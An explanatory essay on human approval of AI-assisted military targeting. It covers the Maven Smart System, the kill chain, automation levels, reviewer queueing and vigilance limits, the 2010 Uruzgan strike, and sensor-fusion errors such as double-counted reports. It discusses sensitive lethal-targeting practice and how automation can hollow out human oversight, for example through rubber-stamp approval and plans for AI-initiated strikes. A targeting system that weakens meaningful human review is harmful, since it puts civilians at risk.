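# Human-in-the-loop decision-making under large volumes of inconsistent sensor data

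## What does a person decide when AI prepares the decision?

In human-in-the-loop decision-making, a system cannot act until a person approves the specific action. Armed forces rely on it because their satellites, drones, radars and radio receivers send in more reports than any staff can read, and many of the reports conflict. Software now sorts this material, picks out possible targets and suggests how to strike them, and a person then approves or rejects the strike. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, summed up the arrangement for a Senate committee in the spring of 2026: "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

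By the time a target reaches the person who approves it, other people and several programs have already chosen where to look, how to label the object in the image and which weapon to propose. How much that person decides depends on how those earlier choices were made.

### From sensor report to strike

The British defence institute RUSI, in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), treats targeting as a process that starts well before any use of force. It cites the British military's definition of targeting as a "command process that identifies, selects and prioritises targets".

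US air forces run that process in two ways. One is deliberate targeting, which covers targets that planners know about early enough to include in the air tasking order, the document that assigns air missions for a 24-hour period. The planning takes 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe the steps in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). From 60 to 36 hours before that period begins, staff develop targets and submit target nominations, which are proposals to consider an object or place for attack. They match the targets to weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers, and then write the order. Even when everything works, three or four days pass between the commander's guidance and the strike. One of the pair watched the delay frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

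Dynamic targeting covers targets found too late for that day's plan and planned targets whose status has changed. Some of these strikes must happen within minutes of a report, and only a few aircraft stand by for them. In *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the U.S. Air Force warns readers not to associate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. Planners can schedule a strike on a vehicle, and a strike on a building can become urgent overnight. The service replaced that edition on 1 May 2026. According to its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the new edition reinforces that dynamic targeting is a process rather than a type of mission.

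A commander who approves a planned strike has time and the help of analysts and lawyers. But the evidence gets older while planners finish the order, and the aircrew are normally authorized to engage without further approval. In a dynamic strike, the evidence may be only minutes old, so the commander may have had only minutes to consider it.

The Air Force lists six steps for dynamic targets: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call these steps the kill chain. Suppose a truck carrying a rocket launcher appears near a town. Forces divide the work between software and staff differently, but one with modern tools might handle the truck as follows.

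To *find* the launcher, image-recognition software scans satellite pictures and draws a box round any shape that resembles one. People decide beforehand which areas to search and which kinds of object matter, and an analyst keeps or discards the box. To *fix* the launcher, somebody has to establish exactly where and what it is. Software can compute coordinates and compare the picture with radar returns or radio signals. A person makes the positive identification, the judgment that the object is a launcher and belongs to the enemy. Italy placed positive identification in this step when it commented on NATO's targeting doctrine (2016). The Air Force asks whether a possible target is friend, foe or neutral, what type of platform it is and, where possible, what it intends to do. Camera images are very useful for identifying the type but show little about intent.

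Then the launcher drives off. To *track* it, software links successive sensor reports into a track, the system's record of what it treats as one object. An operator redirects a drone when the launcher goes out of view, and judges whether the truck that comes out of a tunnel is the one that went in.

Most of the human judgment falls in the step that doctrine writers named *target*. Staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and check for friendly troops nearby, while software ranks the weapons and calculates blast areas. Somebody has to vet the target by checking that the intelligence behind it is accurate and current. Somebody also has to validate it by checking that it still serves the commander's objectives, that a strike fits the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when troops may use force), and that the launcher is at its recorded location. Then a commander approves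 or refuses the strike.

In the *engage* step, software can transmit the fire order, and a crew fires unless someone calls off the strike in time. In the *assess* step, software can compare pictures from before and after the strike. Analysts judge how the strike affected the launcher and anyone near it, and whether to strike again.

### Decision support and the Maven Smart System

An AI decision support system is software that gathers and interprets data and proposes options to a person who decides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who found no single clean definition in the literature, describe such systems by six functions. The system *ingests* data of all kinds, from sensor reports and imagery to weather, chat messages and social media. It *generates* information fitted to one user's job, so that an air defender gets a list of threatening aircraft with the units that could intercept them,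 and a logistics planner gets a list of units about to run short of ammunition. It *enables* users to build their own displays and workflows. It *automates* many of the steps that follow a decision, such as formatting and sending orders. It *shares* its knowledge base with other authorised users, and it *interfaces* with older military systems so that users don't have to retype information such as grid references. The term "support" understates what these systems do, because automating and interfacing also help carry out the decision.

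The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to troops. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over as the main industrial partner. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the think tank CSIS distinguishes the platform from the project's image-recognition programs, which feed it. All US combatant commands now use the platform, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). NATO has a version too, which its Joint Warfare Centre described in *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025).

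A user starts from a map that combines the incoming feeds. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around each potential target in satellite images and drone video, and an analyst reviews the label. Lyngaas describes a demonstration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how the software moves these detections into a "workflow", in effect a list of possible targets for military leaders to consider. Stanley said staff had previously moved detections by hand across eight or nine systems.

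Next, the user selects a target, and the software proposes aircraft or batteries that could strike it, ranked by time to strike, distance and fuel. The military news site Sandboxx calls this tool the AI Asset Tasking Recommender in *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

The request then goes to the chain of command for approval. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, describes a digital path from intelligence analysts to the decision-makers who choose targets, then to the firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage. Once a person has approved, Maven automatically sends the target information and fire orders to the artillery. With large language models, programs that work with ordinary text, an analyst can also question the data in plain words or ask for patterns across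 thousands of detections.

Nobody disputes that Maven is fast. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS writes that the system can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It supports this with figures for speed and staffing, which can't settle whether rigor or judgment suffered because they don't measure errors.

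Analysts also can't approve or reject an object that the models missed, because it gets no yellow box on the screen. To find it, they would have to go back to the raw video, which the system is largely meant to save them from watching.

### In, on and out of the loop

"The loop" is the process by which a decision gets made. DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The End of the Loop* that the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price use the term interchangeably with "algorithmic decisionmaking process". A person is *in* the loop when the system cannot act until they approve the specific action, and *on* the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. The American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis have been able to work in this second way since the 1980s. Once operators switch on automatic mode, the system engages incoming missiles and aircraft by itself.

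People are *out* of the loop when nobody approves the particular attack or stands ready to stop it. A landmine is an old example. Ross Coffman, a retired US general, gave a newer one when Schogol interviewed him for the news site Task & Purpose. He said that America's adversaries were developing guns that use an AI-equipped sensor to detect movement and fire automatically.

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon groups "on the loop" and "out of the loop" systems together. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* reproduces the definition from Directive 3000.09, which covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, even if a supervisor is able to override it.

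According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions", and looks ahead to systems where AI initiates them and people monitor. Initiating a strike involves more than approving it. If software finds a launcher, labels it and pairs it with a missile, a commander who agrees to the strike has clearly approved it, but it is harder to say whether the commander initiated it.

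The three labels also don't describe what a weapon is technically able to do. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy limit forces to using them as semi-autonomous. A new order may be enough to move the operator of such a weapon from in the loop to on the loop.

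### Automating everything except the last step

The loop labels describe who can start or stop an action, but not what happens before it. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model that also covers the earlier steps. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

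A ten-level scale describes the degree of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the person. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, it gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead, so a single level moves the person from "in the loop" to something very like "on the loop".

Maven fits the four-stage model fairly well. Data feeds acquire the information, computer vision and language models do much of the analysis, and the weapon recommender narrows the options. In the fourth stage, the software transmits the order, but only after a person approves it. That person is approving a conclusion that three largely automated stages have produced.

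*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a story by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, illustrates how little human review can involve. A phone enters an area that an army is watching. Software intercepts a text message and translates it from a dialect the analyst cannot read, and the phrase "launching soon" sets off an emergency procedure. The system matches the phone to a man and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, the threshold at which it classes people as enemy fighters. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms, and a superior quickly signs off. Two people have been in the loop, but neither has checked the translation. The story is fiction by a critic of these systems and is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that the definition of "in the loop" does not rule it out.

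Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that people have control only if they understand how the system reaches its decisions and can intervene effectively, so a right of approval alone is not enough. Fecteau, an American officer, similarly worries in the commentary *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* that operators will come to validate the model's logic instead of challenging it.

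Automating data preparation could, however, give people more room for judgment. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, as saying that before such tools his people spent about 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. The figures sound like a rough impression, but if they are anywhere near right, automation could free many hours for analysis. Judgment would benefit only if commanders used those hours for analysis and not for more targets.

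### Ways in which data can be inconsistent

All four stages depend on the reports that enter at the start. Reports are inconsistent when they cannot all be true of the same object at the same time, as when newer evidence contradicts an old record. Missing and duplicated reports fit this definition only loosely, since a gap does not contradict anything by itself, but they distort the picture of the situation in much the same way.

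| Kind | What has gone wrong | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Two reports about one object exclude each other | A radio intercept places a launcher in a wood at noon, while a drone films it on a road 30 km away |
| Stale | The record was right once, and the world has changed | Planners nominate a truck park 60 hours before a strike, and the trucks leave the next day |
| Duplicated | One object or one report appears as several | Two drones film one tank from opposite sides, and the software opens two tracks |
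| Misplaced | A real target carries the wrong location | NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after US planners put a Yugoslav military supply agency at that site |
| Missing | No report exists of something that matters | A battery fails to report the shells it has fired; Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Army supply reports have a reputation for such gaps |
| Deliberately false | The enemy planted the evidence | Troops park a wooden launcher with a heater inside it, to draw missiles |

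Some of these errors come from ordinary office work and have little to do with sensors. Staff who plan US air strikes have kept much of their target list in spreadsheets and slides, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call notoriously difficult to keep synchronised. Two headquarters can then plan from different versions of the list, and the pair warn that this risks killing civilians or friendly troops.

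The kinds also differ in how easy they are to notice. A contradiction shows up once somebody puts the two reports side by side. A duplicate looks like confirmation, because if three databases have copied one old report, a program that counts sources will count three. According to the doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed, AI may quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate them. Comparison would catch the launcher reported in two places at noon, but not an outdated record that every database copied from the same source.

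## Why does the person become the slowest step as data grows?

Sensors produce reports much faster than people can compare them. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imagery company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's images. Since 85 years is about 31,000 days, keeping up with Maxar would take about 31,000 analysts. The entire US intelligence community employs tens of thousands of analysts, according to *Drowning In Data* (Martin, 2026), and they have many other sources to cover.

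By 2019, US drones in the Middle East had recorded more than 4 million hours of video, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. Watching it all once would take 2,000 people a year, if each worked 2,000 hours.

In War on the Rocks' *Targeting the Islamic State*, a Marine targeting officer who served in Iraq in 2016 describes how this affected a small unit. The Islamic State was storing weapons in an old army depot that covered 45 square kilometres and had more than a hundred bunkers, and he had to find out which bunkers it used. A drone circled overhead while an analyst noted any activity. Each day the officer rewatched the noted moments and pasted stills into PowerPoint. At least two other people had already watched the same footage. This target took several months. Over a ten-month deployment, he conducted 60 planned strikes, or about one every five days.

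A bottleneck is the step that limits the output of the whole process. In that unit, the bottleneck was preparation, and the officer thought AI could have cut the work on the depot from months to weeks. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work, which helps explain why armed forces automated the intelligence work first.

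### How a queue forms

Suppose one officer reviews proposed targets and needs two minutes for each on average, so that the review rate *r* is 30 an hour. Proposals arrive at random at an average rate *a*. In the standard model of a single queue, the mean time between a proposal's arrival and the decision is

1 / (*r* − *a*)

The model assumes that review times vary randomly too, that the officer takes proposals in order of arrival, and that *a* stays below *r*.

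| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the officer is busy | Mean time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour |
| 30 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

People can wait an hour for an officer who can, on average, handle everything that comes in, because arrivals bunch together. If nothing arrives for ten minutes, the officer can't save those minutes for the six proposals that come in just afterwards. A busier officer has fewer gaps in which to catch up, so a small rise in arrivals, from 24 to 29 an hour, makes the delay six times as long.

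This delay also produces bad data when targets move. A picture of a launcher may be two minutes old when it joins the queue, but it is more than an hour old when the officer opens it, and the launcher may have left.

At 40 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows by ten every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 80 proposals are waiting, and clearing them would take another two hours and forty minutes. Real staffs would rarely let that happen. They would discard some proposals unread, or spend 90 seconds on each one instead of two minutes. In the second case, nobody would see a queue, because the officer would be keeping up by looking less closely.

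With 29 arrivals an hour, adding a second officer to share a single queue cuts the mean time from an hour to less than three minutes. Martin similarly recommends having more decision-makers and sending fewer decisions through the same chain of command. But armed forces reserve the approval of many strikes for particular commanders, and they can't add commanders the way they add computers. Officers who approve strikes in parallel also have to coordinate, or one may send a missile into an area where another has just sent troops.

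### Faster preparation moves the limit

Preparing a target takes 58 minutes and approving it takes 2, so approval is about 3 percent of the hour. Software then makes preparation 100 times faster, cutting it to 35 seconds. The whole process now takes 2.6 minutes, which is only 23 times faster, and approval accounts for over three quarters of that time. Even if preparation were instant, the process would be only 30 times faster than it was originally, because approval would still take 2 minutes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors.

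The effect on the approver is greater. A team that needed 58 minutes for each target used to send the approving officer about one an hour. It can now send 103 an hour, but the officer can review only 30. Drew Cukor's 97-to-3 split between gathering and analysing data implies a similar result. If software did all the gathering and the analysts spent every freed hour on new targets, they could send about 33 times as many for approval.

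Commanders who want to go faster can shorten only the approval step. Part of the two minutes it takes may be clerical work, such as opening files or finding the right map, which software could take over without any loss. The rest is judgment, which is harder to shorten.

The Marine officer describes another strike, on a house and shed that the Islamic State used to move weapons across the Euphrates. The team had studied the place at length, and headquarters had approved the strike on condition that someone watched for civilians first. Two aircraft were about to begin their final approach when four men walked into the house. The liaison for the strike phoned to ask whether they were armed and whether the target was still valid. The officer had seen them for a few seconds on poor video and could not tell whether they had weapons. He judged from the earlier reporting that they belonged to the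 Islamic State, and the strike went ahead. He writes that he is still not certain they were fighters.

Faster preparation would not have given him longer to think, but he believes that better sensors and software might have given him better evidence. A drone that followed the men from the river might have recorded one of them hiding a weapon, or recorded them rolling up fishing nets. This is probably the best argument for automation at this step, and it has more to do with what the person knows when asked to decide than with how many decisions they can make in an hour.

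### What Maven's throughput figures count

Most public figures on the speed of the Maven Smart System come from Probasco's study of the 18th Airborne Corps or from reporting by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about Project Maven. Others have repeated these figures, often in slightly different words. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) draws on Manson, and Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* draws on the study.

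| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 179 data feeds | Manson, as reported by CSIS and GZERO Media | Sources connected to the system, whether or not they are current or agree |
| About 20 people against more than 2,000 | Probasco | Staff in a targeting cell during exercises, compared with a cell in the 2003 Iraq war |
| 80 targets an hour against 30 | A senior targeting officer, speaking to Manson for Bloomberg in 2024 | His own estimate of how many he could approve with and without Maven |
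| 1,000 decisions an hour | Probasco | A goal, which includes targets dismissed as well as targets chosen |
| Under 100 targets a day, then 1,000, then 5,000 | Manson; the last two also in GZERO Media | Targets the system could process before computer vision, with it, and with language models added |

The most quoted comparison is between the corps's 20 people and the 2,000 in the 2003 cell. Probasco writes that the corps matched the performance of that cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. Her team interviewed people who built and used the system, and attended one development exercise. Her study leaves out operational details because the system is in use, so an outsider can't check what "matched" meant. The 2003 cell also worked in a war, against an enemy who was trying to hide, while the corps was finding practice targets. The figure of 20 also leaves out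 the thousands of people who, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, at first labelled and sorted the data that Maven needed.

The officer's estimate of 80 approvals an hour is the figure that most directly describes the pace of the person in the loop. It allows 45 seconds per target, down from 120. The 75 seconds saved may have been spent searching through files, or may have included some of the thinking, and the estimate doesn't show which. GZERO Media relays Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little view of why the software had flagged each target. One man's experience can't show how common this is. The software's suggestions may have deserved acceptance, but he had little way to tell.

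The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour may be less demanding than it sounds. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, calculates that it means one decision every 3.6 seconds. That is right if one person makes them all, and Army Times does describe the goal as helping "a commander" to process them. But Probasco's text refers to firing units, in the plural, and 13 officers making 80 decisions an hour each could reach 1,000. Vision of Humanity also says that Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, seemingly confirmed that forces had reached the goal. Cooper had said that processes which once took hours or days now took seconds, but a force can have very quick processes without making 1,000 decisions an hour.

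CSIS's source for the last increase, from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, is an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government. An officer who approved 80 targets an hour would finish 640 in an eight-hour shift, so reviewing 5,000 a day would take about eight officers who did nothing else.

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the war, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That average of about 340 a day is well below the claimed capacity of 5,000. The supply of aircraft and munitions may have limited the strikes, staff may have rejected most of the targets the software proposed, or the full capacity may not have been needed. Even the 1,000 targets struck on the opening day are weak evidence of fast decisions, since planners can list fixed targets long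 before a war starts.

To judge its decisions, a force would have to count the approved targets that turned out to be wrong and the rejected ones that turned out to be right, and none of these sources gives such a count. The closest evidence is a recognition test in *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, where the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts did so 84 percent of the time. The agency's director claimed in 2024 that its models met or exceeded human performance, and CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. But recognition is only part of the decision, because a strike on a correctly labeled truck could still be unlawful or pointless.

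### Limits of attention

The queue formula uses a fixed speed for the officer and does not account for mistakes. Psychologists have studied how well people perform when they watch screens for long periods, with discouraging results.

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrol missed signals. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a test that imitated the job. Servicemen sat alone for two hours, watching a pointer move around a blank dial one step each second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular moments, the pointer jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second, and that performance declined only slightly after that. Men who alternated half an hour of watching with half an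 hour of rest stayed close to their early level.

Mackworth's result may not apply well to a reviewer who opens a new case every two minutes, because that reviewer has more to do than his volunteers did. It applies much better to the person on the loop, who mostly waits.

People also miss a larger fraction of targets when the base rate (the share of examined items that are targets) is low, because people who seldom find anything give up each search sooner. In 2005 the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when 1 picture in 100 did.

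Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses happened because people had got used to pressing "no". When the experimenters let them correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. That seems a fair criticism of a simple laboratory task, but experts at work show the effect too. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added a set of mammograms to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12 percent.

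More sensors usually produce more images of empty fields, which lowers the base rate of targets in the raw material. Software that picks out likely targets raises the base rate for the reviewer, which helps with finding launchers. But the reviewer also has to find the software's mistakes, and these become rarer as the software improves. If 1 in 100 flagged items is a false alarm, false alarms are about as rare as the tools in Wolfe's hardest condition. This comparison is an extrapolation, because the experiments tested searches for objects, not errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, could lead reviewers to miss even more mistakes.

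Reviewers also seldom get to work on one thing at a time. In 1995 Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell had volunteers alternate between two simple tasks, classifying letters and classifying digits. Each switch slowed them by a fraction of a second, and some of the delay remained even when they had time to prepare. That delay hardly matters to an officer with two minutes, but losing one's place matters more. Erik Altmann, Gregory Trafton and Zach Hambrick (2014) had people carry out a fixed sequence of steps and interrupted them with a brief typing task. Interruptions of about three seconds doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions of about four and a half seconds, roughly the time it takes to read a chat message, tripled it.

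### How many machines can one person supervise?

Similar arithmetic applies to an operator with several drones. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a measure in 2003 that they called fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep working. In its usual form it is

fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator needs to get it working acceptably again. If a drone can search by itself for nine minutes and then needs one minute of instructions, the operator can serve nine other drones in the meantime, for a total of ten.

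This assumes that the operator turns to each drone at the moment it needs help. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell pointed out in 2008 that drones wait, and added the waiting time *WT*:

fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

With two minutes of waiting, the same operator can manage four drones instead of ten. Cummings and Mitchell distinguished several causes of delay: the operator needs time to recall what a particular drone was doing, the drone may have to queue behind others, and the operator may not notice that it needs attention. In their simulations, waiting reduced the predicted number of drones an operator could manage by up to 67 percent, and failure to notice was the largest cause. Even with a highly automated system, in which the operator handled only exceptions, the number fell by 36 percent.

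Their result implies that autonomy helps less than is commonly hoped. Longer neglect times let one person supervise more machines, but each added machine lengthens the queue and gives the operator one more thing to lose track of. *WT* therefore grows with the fleet, and the gain is smaller than the formula suggests with *WT* held fixed. The formula also counts only whether machines keep working. It would count ten busy drones even if the operator made poor decisions about what all ten of them saw.

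### Uruzgan, February 2010

A strike in Afghanistan shows what can happen when one crew has to follow several streams of information at once. Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US special forces team was operating with Afghan soldiers near a village in Uruzgan province. The Americans suspected that three vehicles driving in the area carried fighters coming to attack the team. A Predator drone followed the vehicles for more than three hours.

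The drone's crew, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, flew the aircraft, pointed the camera, talked by radio to the troops in Afghanistan, and read typed messages from image analysts in Florida who were watching the same video. The commander on the ground relied on what the crew told him. When the analysts typed that they could see children, the crew questioned this and passed on a report of adolescents. The crew also spent much of the time looking for weapons. By the time helicopters fired on the vehicles, the convoy was miles from the team and driving away from it. The passengers were civilians. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the official investigation, found that the attack killed up to 23 people and wounded 12.

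McHale concluded that the ground commander did not understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. He blamed command posts that functioned badly and failed to analyse the evidence for the commander, as well as the Predator crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting. Overload became a prominent explanation in January 2011, when Thom Shanker and Matt Richtel reported in the New York Times that Army and Air Force officials attributed the failure partly to the crew having to watch video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges. One senior officer told them that slowing down and thinking deliberately would have prevented the deaths.

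The two accounts are compatible, but they point to different remedies. If overload was the main cause, fewer feeds or better software might have saved the passengers. If the crew had already made up their minds, they might have explained away the report of children even with less data to handle. The second possibility deserves weight because the crew read the analysts' message and argued with it. Several people in Nevada and Florida also had more than three hours to look at three vehicles. Measured by time alone, that is a far lighter load than one target every 45 seconds.

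## What changes when the data disagree?

When the image analysts in Florida typed that they could see children in the Uruzgan convoy, the Predator crew had to decide whether they and the analysts meant the same passengers, whose reading of the video to trust, and whether to wait for a better view. A message that agreed with what the crew already believed would not have required any of these decisions.

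Contradictions lengthen a queue by raising the average review time. For illustration, suppose an officer usually needs two minutes per target, but one case in ten contains a contradiction and takes 12 minutes instead. The average case then takes three minutes, and the officer can review 20 an hour instead of 30. If 24 cases arrive each hour, the officer could keep up before but now falls four further behind every hour. Waiting for another satellite pass may settle a contradiction, but the first report ages in the meantime.

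Somebody also has to find the contradictions. Ten reports form 45 pairs that might concern the same object, and a hundred reports form 4,950. That is too many for staff to compare by hand, so software does most of the comparing as part of sensor fusion, which combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what is there.

### From many reports to one symbol

Fusion software first brings the reports to a common time and place. A truck at 60 km/h covers a kilometre a minute, so two accurate reports taken a minute apart put it in two different places. The software moves the older position forward using the truck's estimated speed, but the error grows quickly. Bath (2002), in *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*, calculated this growth for naval radars that track aircraft. The margin of error 14 seconds after a measurement was about three times the margin after 2 seconds for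 a fairly inaccurate radar, and five times for an accurate one.

Position errors are harder to remove. If a crew sets up a radar one degree out of line, it shows everything 10 kilometres away about 175 metres to one side, and more reports from that radar repeat the error. Two radars with different alignment errors can show one truck as two. Engineers call the correction registration, and *Tutorial on Multisensor Management and Fusion Algorithms for Target Tracking* (Kalandros, Trailović and colleagues) lists it among the problems specific to tracking.

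Next, the software matches each new report to a track. Radar detections look much alike whichever aircraft caused them, so the software relies mostly on position. It predicts where each tracked object should be now and draws a region around the prediction that should contain the object with, say, 99 percent confidence. It draws a similar region around the new detection. If the regions overlap, the detection may belong to the track.

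When a friendly and a hostile aircraft pass close to each other, a loose matching rule can swap their tracks, so that the friendly aircraft is labeled "hostile". As Bath points out, a missile aimed at the hostile track will then go to the friendly aircraft, and nobody will shoot at the real enemy. A strict rule makes such swaps less likely but can split one aircraft into two tracks, and the defenders may then launch two salvos when one would be enough. Accounts of how the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 also give confused track data as part of the explanation.

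Once the software has matched two reports, it combines them. Suppose two independent estimates of a position, *x*₁ and *x*₂, have variances *v*₁ and *v*₂ (the variance is the average squared error). The standard method gives more weight to the more precise estimate:

fused position = (*x*₁/*v*₁ + *x*₂/*v*₂) / (1/*v*₁ + 1/*v*₂)

fused variance = 1 / (1/*v*₁ + 1/*v*₂)

If a drone puts a launcher at kilometre 10 of a road and a radar puts it at kilometre 11, each with a variance of 1, the software places it at kilometre 10.5 with a variance of 0.5. If the radar instead puts it at kilometre 14, the two 99 percent regions, which reach about 2.6 kilometres in each direction, still overlap, so the software may accept the match. It then places the launcher at kilometre 12, two kilometres from where either sensor detected it, and again gives a variance of 0.5. The variance formula uses only the sensors'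 variances, not their position estimates, so the result looks equally certain however far apart the two estimates are.

If the software rejects the match instead, the display shows two launchers. The person at the screen sees either an average or a second target, but does not see that the sensor data conflict.

### Rare targets and second opinions

Software also has to identify objects, and how often its identifications are right depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 1 percent are launchers. It finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. That gives 90 correct flags and 495 false alarms, so only about 15 percent of its flags are right. The detector classifies about 95 percent of all objects correctly, but other objects outnumber launchers by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5 percent of them produces more false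 alarms than there are launchers.

Checking every flag a second time helps less if the second check makes the same mistakes as the first.

| Method | Launchers flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Second check with the same error rates, independent of the detector | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Second check that wrongly passes half of the detector's false alarms | 81 | 248 | 25% |
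| Second check that repeats all of the detector's errors | 90 | 495 | 15% |

An independent check raises the share of detections that are real launchers from 15 to 77 percent, but also causes nine more launchers to be missed. Independence is hard to get, because two programs that learned from the same pictures may both mistake a crane truck for a launcher, and an analyst who looks at the same blurred image may too. The reviewer sees two confirmations whether or not the checks are independent, and can't tell from them whether the chance of a real launcher is 77 percent or 15.

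### Counting one report twice

A check is least independent when it compares data with a copy of the same data. Before NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, staff reviewed the target against databases. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress in July 1999 that the review had compared the target's details with information the same analysts had entered, and he described the process as circular.

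Networks can produce the same circle automatically. One headquarters sends its estimate to another, which combines it with its own data and sends the result back. If the first headquarters treats the result as independent of its own estimate, it counts its own report twice. By the formula above, counting one report ten times would shrink its apparent typical error from 100 metres to 32 metres without any new observation.

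Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a remedy in 1997 called covariance intersection. It replaces the formula for the variance with

1/*v* = *ω*/*v*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*v*₂

where *ω* is a weight between 0 and 1. Because the two weights add up to 1, the software never counts more than one full report's worth of evidence. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the simplest case, two estimates that each have a variance of 1. The ordinary formula would halve the variance, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1.

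For a single number, the method can never do better than the more precise of the two estimates. In two dimensions it can improve on both, for example when two radars in different places each measure distance well and direction badly. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the method guarantees a consistent result, meaning one that does not overstate its precision, however the errors in the estimates are correlated. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no other method of bounding the error does better for two estimates when the correlation is completely unknown. They note that this need not hold for three or more.

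To provide this guarantee, covariance intersection gives up much of the value of sources that really are independent. The guarantee also depends on accurate error estimates, because if somebody has understated the error of an old report, the method carries the mistake forward. The combined variance still doesn't depend on how far apart the estimates are, so although the method protects against false agreement, it does nothing about open disagreement.

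Provenance, the record of where each piece of information came from, would make much of this caution unnecessary. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* that no fusion method can tell from the numbers alone whether two identical outputs come from one picture or two. Their method, designed for robots that work beside people, groups outputs by recorded origin. For each action, it takes the smallest amount of support within each group and adds these amounts across groups. When they copied every output up to eight times, none of the 720 decisions in the test changed.

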